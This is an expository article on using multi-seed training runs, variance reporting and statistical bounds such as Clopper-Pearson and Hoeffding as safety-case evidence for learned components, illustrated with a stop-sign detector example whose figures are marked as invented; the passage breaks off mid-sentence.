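# Multi-seed evaluation and variance reporting as assurance evidence for learned components

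## Why two training runs give different models, and what a safety case has to show

A learned component, such as the detector that picks out road signs in a car's camera images, is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Developers usually report its performance as the score of one trained model on one set of test examples. In multi-seed evaluation, the developer trains the component many times, changing only the random choices in training, then tests every model and reports how far the scores spread. Engineers and researchers disagree on whether such a report should count as evidence that a product is safe, and on what exactly it would be evidence of.

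A training pipeline is a fixed combination of data, network architecture (how the network's layers fit together), settings, code and hardware. Each execution of the pipeline is a training run, and each run produces one model, which consists of the architecture and the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. One model, called the deployed model, then goes into the product with its weights frozen.

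A fixed training pipeline can produce different models from the same data because several of its steps are random. If *D* stands for the data and *s* for all the random choices in one run, the pipeline works like a function *A* that returns the model *A(D, s)*. Because *s* is drawn at random, the model is a random draw from all the models the pipeline could have produced. Each of those models has a true performance *L(s)*, its average performance over the inputs it would meet in operation, which a finite test set can only estimate.

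### Where chance enters a training run

A pseudo-random number generator determines most of the random choices in a training run. Its starting number, the seed, fixes its entire output, so those choices repeat when the seed is reused and change when a new seed is used.

Training makes small corrections to a model's weights, so the weights need initial values. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) describes a common method, which draws each weight from a bell-shaped distribution around zero. The width of the distribution depends on the number of connections into the layer.

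The order of the data is another source of variation between runs. The software feeds examples to the network in small batches and corrects the weights after each batch. Developers commonly reshuffle the examples before every epoch, which is one full pass through the data. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), they do this to stop the order of the data from affecting the result. But reshuffling also gives every run a different sequence of corrections.

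Many pipelines also use data augmentation, which randomly flips, crops or rotates training images to get more variety from a limited dataset. Dropout adds randomness inside the network. During training, it sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero, which makes the network less likely to fit accidental details of the training examples.

Earlier in development, the developer splits the available data, usually at random, into a training set, a validation set for comparing settings and a test set for the final score. Ideally each run would use fresh data from the real world, but the dataset is finite, so *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats repeated random splits as the best available substitute. Unlike a new shuffle, a new split changes both the training data and the test data, so a change in score can come from either.

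Hyperparameter search also depends on chance. Hyperparameters are the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each correction. Developers try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. If the search draws combinations at random, or if the validation scores are noisy, two searches can end with different settings and so, strictly speaking, different pipelines. To include this effect in the reported spread, a developer has to repeat the search in every run. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, counts the seed itself as a hyperparameter that a developer may safely search over to find a good model.

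The last source of variation is the order in which the hardware does arithmetic. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and their fastest routines do not always fix the order. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation from cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines. Seeds do not control this variation, so a developer can only switch it off, which made training about 15% slower in Summers and Dinneen's setting.

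Whether a developer can repeat a run exactly depends on the machine. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fixed separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation and got the same network every time. In the experiments reported in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on specialised processors still disagreed in some predictions when the other random choices were held constant, and only runs on an ordinary CPU matched perfectly. That paper calls the hardware effect unavoidable, which is too strong, because cuDNN has a deterministic mode.

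### How a rounding error becomes a different model

A difference of 0.003% can matter because training a deep network tends to make small initial differences grow. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with every random choice fixed. They then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows. The two models differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three.

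By the end of training the gap had nearly closed, at 90.0% against 90.12%. But models with similar overall scores can still differ on individual pictures. When the same researchers varied the ordinary random choices, pairs of finished models gave different answers on more than a tenth of the test pictures.

A single-layer network trained in the usual way has one best solution, and Summers and Dinneen found that small disturbances barely changed its path during training. Deep networks have many good solutions, and training that improves the weights step by step settles in whichever one it happens to reach, so two runs can give different models. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the main functional-safety standard for cars, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) call this instability and list it among the features of machine learning that complicate safety assessment, because it makes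 parts of an earlier assessment hard to reuse after retraining.

Randomness can also arise when a finished model is in use. A chatbot that samples each next word from a probability distribution can give different answers to the same question, even though its weights haven't changed. A frozen sign detector normally gives the same output for the same image, apart from rounding differences. This section is about a separate source of variation, the differences between models produced by different training runs.

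### Safety case, claim and evidence

In many safety-critical industries, developers have to do more than pass a test. The SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, defines an assurance case in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system will work as intended in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case which argues that a system is acceptably safe. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that UK law requires the nuclear industry to produce one.

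A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads". Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the developer breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to be supported by evidence, such as a test result, an analysis or an inspection record. For example, the claim that the vehicle stops where it must depends on the claim that it notices stop signs in time, which depends in turn on the claim that its detector finds a large enough share of them. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case* also requires the developer to state the assumptions behind the argument. The standard covers the structure of an assurance case but not the quality of its contents, so an assessor still has to judge whether a given test result supports the claim above it. For a learned component, that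 judgement depends on what the claim is about.

### One accuracy figure, two open questions

Suppose the only evidence is that one model, from one training run, scored 96% on the test set. An assessor can ask whether this model is good enough and whether the pipeline reliably produces good models. The score is much stronger evidence on the first question than on the second.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to illustrate the difference between evaluating a trained classifier and evaluating the method that trains it. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it in. It needs to know that classifier's accuracy, which it can estimate, with a confidence interval, from a large enough separate test set. The calculation would be the same if the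 company had written the classifier after interviewing an expert. A company that sells a junk-mail filter needs to know how well the classifiers produced by its learning method tend to perform, because the filter learns separately from each user's mail. Dietterich concluded that a statistical procedure for evaluating a learning method must run the method several times, since one run cannot show the effect of a different training set or random start.

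A sign detector with frozen weights resembles the blood-cell instrument, but it becomes more like the mail filter if the manufacturer plans to retrain it every few months and reuse the original safety argument.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between an artifact and the procedure that made it. Most published findings about BERT, a widely used language model, rested on the one copy that Google had released. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more, with new initial weights and new data orders. The original scored within the range of the 25 on most tasks, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse on a question-answering test. They acknowledge that small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. Even so, it remained open whether findings about the released copy held for BERT in general.

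A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how a model will behave on other kinds of data, and more test data of the same kind would not fix this. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. For safety purposes, underspecification means that many models meet the stated requirements equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues look for it with stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs that the ordinary test set covers thinly or not at all.

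They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault. Some skin-cancer classifiers learned to rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, every run would probably learn to rely on it, and comparing runs would not expose the problem. With underspecification, what a model learns to rely on depends on chance differences between runs, because the training data don't determine it.

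In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy barely varied, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then used a verification program to count how many of 100 images each network would provably still classify the same way after any small change to the pixels. At one size of change, the mean was 54.3 images and the standard deviation was 28.9. The near-equal accuracy was partly built in, because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% on the test set. The program also had a limit of five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not show that a network was fragile. Still, someone who saw only the accuracy figures would have treated the ten networks as interchangeable.

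Sometimes retraining with new seeds changes the results very little. *Eddeep* (2026), which presents a tool for correcting distortions in brain scans, notes that results from one trained model capture variation across patients but not across training runs. The developers retrained the tool's image-alignment network with five more seeds. One run made no progress for 47 epochs, compared with 4 to 12 for most runs, but all six finished with nearly the same validation loss, with a standard deviation of 0.44% of the mean. This is reassuring about ordinary scans, but an underspecified pipeline would also produce equal scores on ordinary data, so the comparison does not show how the six models would handle unusual scans.

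### A stop-sign detector as the working example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, gives a worked example of applying ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It starts with the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins then derives a requirement for the learned component from the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs and the braking distance on a bad road. The component must correctly detect the stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

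Hawkins describes a developer who starts from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which makes the initial weights less random but leaves the other sources of randomness in place. The developer then trains a large number of distinct candidates, keeps those that meet the requirements on internal test data, and selects the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. The final test of that model uses data assembled by people outside the development team. The deployed model is therefore not a random draw from the pipeline, because it was chosen for its test performance.

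The requirement and the setting come from Hawkins, but the figures below are invented. Snow is also an invented addition to his list of difficult conditions, which consists of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 30, one of which yields the deployed model |
| Stop signs in the test set | 2,000, with one frame per sign |
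| Test signs partly covered by snow | 60 of the 2,000 |
| Signs that the deployed model finds | 1,930 of 2,000 |
| Snow-covered signs that the deployed model finds | 58 of 60 |

Using a single frame per sign is a simplification. A real camera records many frames of each sign as the car approaches, and a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The binomial model is the standard way to analyze counts of successes and failures, and Dong and colleagues also start from it. It assumes that each trial is independent. That assumption is reasonable with one frame from each of 2,000 separately chosen signs, and the requirement's 95% of frames then becomes 95% of signs.

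## The view that results should be reported as distributions over runs

Some researchers hold that results for a pipeline with random steps should be reported as a distribution of scores over many runs, and that a single score is never adequate. The distribution shows how often a run reaches a given score. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed this argument in the most detail because their scores can vary greatly from run to run.

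In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase its total reward, called the return. Besides the usual random choices in training, the agent tries random actions to explore, and the environment may respond at random. Because the agent learns from the situations its own actions lead to, early luck can affect the rest of training.

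### Two averages of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran a common algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot return against the amount of training, within each group. The two average curves were far enough apart to look like results from two different algorithms. A t-test, a standard check for a difference between two averages, gave a p-value of 0.0016.

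The p-value deserves less weight than the curves. Both groups came from the same pipeline, so there was no real difference between them, and a well-calibrated test would give a value that low in only about one such experiment in 600. Either the split was very unlucky or the test was unreliable with so few runs. In both cases, averaging five runs gave a misleading result, and five runs was normal at the time. In the seven papers that Henderson and colleagues listed, most results came from three to five runs, and two papers averaged only their best few.

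Fixing the seed would make such a result repeatable, but it wouldn't show how the algorithm performs with other seeds. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, add that nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

### Published rankings that changed

Reimers and Gurevych studied language processing, where two teams had built systems that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 score of 91.21% and claimed a significant improvement over the 90.94% reported by Lample and colleagues. F1 combines the share of names that a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

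Reimers and Gurevych retrained the first system 86 times and the second 41 times, changing only the seed. The median scores were 90.64% and 90.81%, which reversed the published order, and the second system's scores also varied less. None of the 86 reruns reached the published 91.21%. The researchers then trained 1,830 other network configurations twice each. On the same name-finding task, the median difference between two seeds was 0.38 percentage points, more than the 0.27 points between the two published scores. The largest difference on any task was between 82.5% and 74.3%, which they describe as a rare extreme.

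Comparing runs on validation data may not help a developer avoid bad ones. For the Lample system, the rankings of runs on validation and test data were only weakly correlated (0.23). The run with the best validation score reached 90.31% on the test set, near the bottom of the range, and the run with the second-best validation score reached 91.00%.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) did a much larger study in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Their main benchmark, Atari 100k, gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of several published algorithms 100 times on every game, and the study took at least 2,400 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a researcher with only a few runs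 could have published.

They also reanalysed results from other benchmarks, mostly using run-by-run scores that other teams supplied. The table lists some published rankings that no longer held or became doubtful.

| Benchmark | Published ranking | After reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | OTR above DER | DER may be better |
| Atari 100k | CURL above DER | DER is better when both are scored in the same way |
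| Atari, with 200 million frames of training | M-IQN above Rainbow | The confidence intervals overlap heavily |
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated robots) | Nearly every method above an earlier one | Most do not consistently outrank the methods they claimed to beat |
| Procgen (16 games) | UCB-DrAC above PLR | UCB-DrAC has a 40–50% chance of doing better on a random game |

Only the first two rows suggest a reversed order, and the second has little to do with seeds, because CURL's published figure was the best of ten evaluations during training while DER's was a final score. In the other rows, the evidence was too weak to support the claim, but that does not mean the methods are equally good. The study is therefore good evidence that few-run comparisons are unreliable, but it does not show that most published rankings are wrong.

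### Three tools on a small example

Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools for reporting results when runs are few. The invented scores below show how the tools work. The scores come from four runs of a stop-sign detector, fewer than the 30 in the earlier example. Each model is tested in two conditions, which stand in for two games.

| Run | Signs found in clear weather | Signs found in snow |
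|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | 97% | 96% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% |
| 4 | 99% | 60% |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the pooled scores. Dropping the lowest two and the highest two of the eight scores leaves 94, 96, 97 and 97, so the interquartile mean is 96%, while the ordinary mean is 91.75%. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean to the ordinary mean because a few extreme scores cannot dominate it. They also prefer it to the median, which depends on only one or two middle scores and so needs more runs to give a stable estimate.

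The stratified bootstrap puts a confidence interval around such a figure. It imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new sets of scores from the existing ones. "Stratified" means that scores are drawn separately for each condition, here four from the clear-weather column and four from the snow column, with repeats allowed. One draw might be 97, 99, 99 and 98 in clear weather and 60, 60, 94 and 96 in snow, with an interquartile mean of 96.25%. Normally a computer makes thousands of random draws, but this example has only 65,536 possible draws, all equally likely. The middle 95% of their interquartile means run from 87% to 97%. The lower limit is far below 96% because some draws contain the 60 three or four times, and trimming can't remove them all.

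Four runs are too few for such an interval to be trustworthy. The method worked well on Atari 100k with ten runs per game, but Agarwal and colleagues could pool scores from 26 games. Even with 30 runs, many of the 95% intervals for the mean score on a single game contained the true mean less than 95% of the time. A safety-related component with one task or a handful of conditions gives far fewer scores to pool.

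A performance profile keeps the whole distribution. With *M* tasks and *N* runs on each, it gives, for every level *τ*, the share of scores above that level:

*F(τ)* = (number of scores above *τ*) / (*M* × *N*)

In the example, seven of the eight scores are above 90%, five are above 95% and one is above 98%. The share of runs scoring above *τ*, plotted against *τ*, forms a curve that falls from 1 to 0, and a group of failed runs appears as a drop at the low end. Such groups are common in reinforcement learning. When Agarwal and colleagues plotted 100 runs of one algorithm on each Atari game, most of the distributions were lopsided, had long tails or had more than one peak, and a mean and standard deviation describe such distributions poorly.

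### Measuring the worst runs

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, come closest to a safety concern because they measure how severe the bad cases are. They note that unpredictable performance can be costly or even dangerous in real applications. They measure variation over time within one training run, between runs, and between repeated trials of one finished policy. *Let's Play Again* (2019) also studied this last kind of variation, within a single trained model, in Atari games.

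For each kind of variation, Chan and colleagues measure both spread and risk. Spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They avoid the standard deviation because scores during training often cluster at two levels, one near the starting score and one near the final score. But the interquartile range leaves out the tails, so they measure risk separately with conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance:

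CVaR*α*(*X*) = E[*X* | *X* ≤ VaR*α*(*X*)]

Here *X* is the score and VaR*α*(*X*), the value at risk, is the level that a share *α* of scores fall at or below. Conditional value at risk is the average of the scores at or below that level. For the four snow scores and *α* = 25%, the worst quarter is the one run that scored 60%, so the conditional value at risk is 60%.

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated-robot tasks. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance and beat the other three, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both were relatively unreliable across repeated trials. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a clearly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. A developer who chose by median performance alone could therefore pick the less reliable algorithm.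 The Atari comparison is weaker evidence about bad runs because it had only five runs per game, so the worst fifth was a single run.

Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies them to agents that defend computer networks, using the interquartile range for variation between training runs and conditional value at risk for repeated trials of a finished policy.

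### What papers report today

Reinforcement learning papers now normally base each result on several runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review, describes 5 to 20 runs, summarised by a mean and standard deviation, as standard practice. Sun, Zhu and colleagues, in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), trained policies for steering microscopic robots through blood vessels. For their main training comparisons, they ran each setting ten times and plotted the mean with a 95% confidence interval. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence."

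A few runs can still mislead. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared intervals from 3 seeds and from 20. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not.

There seems to be no recent count of papers that report several runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading conference, and found that 91% of those with experiments compared performance. They also note that highly cited papers in the field often use one, three or five seeds. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined statistical methods and reproducibility, but it does not include the number of training runs among the areas it lists.

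Even where several runs are normal, papers often publish only a summary of them. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the average and the best result over three seeds, without error bars, according to its answer to a checklist question about error bars or similar information. A safety assessor could not tell from those two figures how bad the worst run was.

### Ranking algorithms and meeting a safety limit

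The main objection to using these methods in a safety case is that researchers designed them to rank algorithms, whereas an assessor needs to know whether a component reaches a required level of performance and how far below it a bad run could fall.

In their published comparisons, Chan and colleagues divide each measure by the algorithm's own level or range of performance, then convert the results into ranks within each task. An algorithm can therefore rank first for reliability and still be unsafe if all the others are worse. The probability of improvement, which Agarwal and colleagues used for Procgen, is also purely relative, and it doesn't account for the size of the improvement.

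Averages that trim the tails are also a poor fit, because they can hide a failed run. In the example, the interquartile mean of 96% is above the stop-sign detector's 95% requirement, although run 4 misses 40% of the signs in snow. If run 4 missed every sign in snow, the interquartile mean would still be 96%. Trimming makes sense for a researcher with few runs who wants a stable comparison, but in a safety case the failed run may be the most important finding. Jordan and colleagues similarly argue that researchers looking for algorithms that work reliably on each problem should use a measure that includes the lower tail.

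*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which presents a system that uses a language model to improve learning algorithms, reports results on MountainCar, a task where a run either succeeds with a return of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. The improved algorithm succeeded in eight of ten runs, with a mean return of −144.9. An earlier set of three runs included two failures and had a mean of −178.6. Dropping the two highest and two lowest scores from the ten runs would remove both failures and leave an average of about −130, the same as if every run had succeeded. Reporting that two of the ten runs failed is more informative than either the full mean or the trimmed one.

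A confidence interval around the mean can mislead an assessor too, because it narrows as the developer adds runs, while the spread between individual models does not. Chan and colleagues reject confidence intervals as a measure of variability for this reason. With a thousand runs, a developer could know the mean to within a fraction of a point even if one detector in four failed in snow.

Performance profiles carry over if the developer keeps the scores in their original units and draws a separate profile for each important condition. In the example, all four models exceed 95% in clear weather but only one does in snow, a difference hidden by the pooled figure of five scores in eight. Conditional value at risk also carries over if it stays in the original units rather than being converted to a rank. The optimality gap, Agarwal and colleagues' term for the average amount by which scores fall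 short of a chosen target, carries over too. With a target of 95%, the shortfalls in the example are 1, 2 and 35 points, and the average over all eight scores is 4.75 points. Because the gap is an average, the developer needs to report the profile with it.

None of these tools can reveal failures too rare to appear in the available runs. Test-sampling noise also widens the measured spread, and more runs do not always help. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small simulated worlds, used only 64 test maps, which left so much uncertainty about one algorithm that no number of seeds could have determined its success rate to within five percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the result of every run, which would let an assessor check any limit the safety case requires.

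A profile over all runs also describes a model picked at random, whereas the stop-sign developer picks the best candidate. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training *N* models and keeping the best is a different procedure from training one. A developer would have to repeat the whole selection several times to measure how well that procedure works. The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because luck on the test helps a candidate win. *RLDISCOVER* reports such an effect for learning algorithms that the system had selected as the best of many candidates, whose scores fell on seven of nine tasks when they were re-evaluated.

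## The view that only the frozen model needs evidence

A car on the road contains one set of weights. In the stop-sign example, the other 29 models never leave the developer's computers, so they cannot cause or prevent an accident. On this view, an assessor who wants to know whether the car will detect stop signs should test only the detector in the car. Dietterich's blood-cell company was in that position, and Dong and colleagues designed their reliability method for models that have already been trained.

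Two detectors with identical weights behave identically, whether the weights came from the first training run or the best of a thousand. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a fault in frozen, deterministic software produces the same failure every time the same input arrives in the same state. The assessor is uncertain only about which inputs trigger failures and which inputs the program will receive. Training more models does not directly reveal either.

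### Why the training history drops out

Let *p* be the probability that the frozen detector misses a stop sign drawn at random from the signs it will encounter in operation. Nobody knows *p*, but it is fixed once the weights are frozen. If the developer tests the detector on *n* signs drawn independently from the same population, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with parameters *n* and *p*.

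The training procedure affects only the value of *p* in this calculation. A statistical limit that is wrong in at most 5% of tests, whatever the value of *p*, is therefore equally valid for detectors from erratic and stable pipelines. A detector that memorised its training pictures has a high *p* and will probably do badly on new pictures. The limit also remains valid if the developer picks the best of many runs, provided they chose it using data other than the test data.

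### Three bounds

The exact bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the largest miss probability that the test result does not rule out. If the detector misses *k* of *n* signs, the probability of a result at least that good is

P(at most *k* misses) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signs out of *n*. This probability falls as *p* rises. The upper limit on the miss probability is the value of *p* at which it equals 5%, because any higher value would make so good a result rarer than one test in twenty. Subtracting that limit from 1 gives a lower limit on the share of signs the detector finds, with 95% confidence. The confidence belongs to the method: in repeated tests, it would give a limit that is too optimistic at most 5% of the time.

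With no misses, the sum reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A detector that misses none of 2,000 signs has a miss probability below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

The Hoeffding bound also covers graded scores between 0 and 1, such as how much of each sign the detector's box covers. It starts from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Applying this to the exponential of *λ* times the total error, for any positive *λ*, limits the chance that the average score exceeds its true value by *t* or more to exp(−*λnt* + *nλ*²/8). The limit is tightest at *λ* = 4*t*, which gives

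P(average score − true average ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²)

For 95% confidence, *t* is the square root of ln(20)/(2*n*). The trials must be independent, but they need not all have the same chance of success. The margin is no narrower for a detector that finds 97% of signs than for one that finds 50%.

| Test result | Score | Exact lower bound | Hoeffding lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs: 1,930 of 2,000 | 96.5% | 95.7% | 93.8% |
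| Snow-covered signs: 58 of 60 | 96.7% | 89.9% | 80.9% |
| Snow-covered signs, if the detector had found all 60 | 100% | 95.1% | 84.2% |

The detector meets the 95% requirement overall under the exact bound. If its true detection rate were only 95%, it would miss 70 or fewer of 2,000 signs in less than one test in a thousand. The Hoeffding bound is below 95% on the same data, so the exact bound is the better choice for a developer with yes-or-no results.

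In snow the detector scored slightly better, but the test does not show that it meets the requirement there. A detector that found exactly 95% of snow-covered signs would do at least this well, missing two or fewer of 60, in about 42% of tests. With only 60 signs, the detector would have needed a perfect score. At the score it got, the developer would need roughly 500 snow-covered signs. The overall result is little help, because the detector could have missed 15 of the 60 and still passed.

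### What the test data have to be like

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, set three conditions on the test data. The developer must not have used the data in development, the data must represent the conditions of use, and the labels must be right. Their example is also a stop-sign detector, with a much stricter target than Hawkins's. The probability of missing a sign without warning the rest of the system must be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 images, the detector passes only if it has fewer than 149 such misses.

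They then calculate how wrong labels lower the permitted number of misses. If 0.1% of the images have a wrong label and, in the worst case, each of those hides a miss, the number of misses must stay below 64. Use outside the intended conditions also lowers the limit. If such use makes up 0.05% of the total, for instance because a car approved for German roads crosses into France, and the detector always fails there, the permitted miss rate falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. Testing on more images of the same kind would not correct either error.

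Reusing the test set breaks the first condition. If a developer tests one inadequate model after another on the same signs, each has up to a 5% chance of passing. For ten models fixed in advance, the developer can keep the risk that any inadequate model passes within 5% by testing each at 99.5% confidence. This correction is not enough if the developer adjusts each model to find the signs the previous one missed.

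### Very low failure rates

The snow-covered signs are a small example of an old problem in software safety, which is that rare events need very large tests. By the rule of three, showing that a failure probability is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked through the case of civil aircraft, where a common requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate *λ*. If the observer starts out treating every rate as equally plausible, the failure-free test changes the weight on each rate to *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀). Averaging the survival probability exp(−*λt*) over those weights gives

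P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for a long time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. Demonstrating a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours would therefore need 10⁹ hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer can reach high confidence sooner only by being highly confident before the test. In another of their examples, the required median time to failure was a million hours and the test lasted a thousand. To accept the program, the observer had to believe before the test that the program had almost an even chance of surviving a million hours.

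Evidence about the development process could in principle justify such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini asked how far a record of successful products supports the next product of the same process. Starting from ignorance, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Thirty successes give 31/32, or about 97%, which is far too weak for a claim about one failure in a billion. The result also assumes that the attempts are independent and alike, and that someone has established that each earlier product met the requirement. For training runs, satisfying the last assumption would mean solving the original testing problem for each of the thirty earlier models. Process evidence may be more useful for a modest requirement, where it could be combined with a direct test.

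Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion by counting inputs. If a program handles *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, then over *t* hours

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ

Their example is a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second and may have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. The limit per input is therefore about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that exactly met the requirement would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

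In their calculation, the expected test time drops to 1.32 years if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because real-time programs rarely work that way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. They noted that faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but the main doubts then moved to whether the simulation and the checking of answers could be trusted.

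A stop-sign detector with a 95% requirement can still be tested directly. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that no single piece of software needs extreme reliability, and cited UK nuclear guidance that barred designers from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 failure-free trials would support a claim at that level. Direct testing could not practically support a claim that the whole car misses a stop sign only once in a billion encounters.

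### Many frames of the same sign

The calculations so far assume one frame per sign, but real test sets often come from video, where results for frames of the same sign are correlated. Kläs and colleagues list this correlation among the threats to a valid test, and Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

Survey statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. Suppose the test set holds *m* frames of each sign, *N* frames in all, and any two frames of the same sign have correlation *ρ* in whether the detector misses them. The variance of the measured miss rate is then 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be with independent frames, because each frame also varies together with *m* − 1 others. The effective sample size is

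*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the 2,000 frames came from 200 signs, with ten frames each and a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same sign, the effective sample would be about 364. At the same score of 96.5%, the lower bound would drop from 95.7% to about 94.5%, and the detector would no longer pass. If all ten frames of a sign always gave the same result, the effective sample would be 200 and the bound 93.5%. The developer would need to drive past more signs rather than record at a higher frame rate. Results on separate signs may also be correlated if one car filmed them on one snowy afternoon, and the developer should then treat each drive as one trial.

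Correlation between misses also affects safety. A car can miss a sign in one frame and still stop in time if it detects the sign in the next. A detector with a 5% miss rate per frame would almost never miss the same sign ten times in a row if its misses were independent, but if its misses were perfectly correlated, it would never detect 5% of signs. Its per-frame detection rate would be 95% in both cases.

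### Weighting the test by how the product is used

A test result applies to the mix of conditions in the test set. Reliability engineers describe the mix of conditions in actual use with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Zhao illustrates why this profile matters with a study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent fewer failures than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

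Dong and colleagues use the profile to estimate the probability that a trained classifier gets a random input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input will fall in each cell, and test how often the classifier errs on random inputs within it. The overall estimate is

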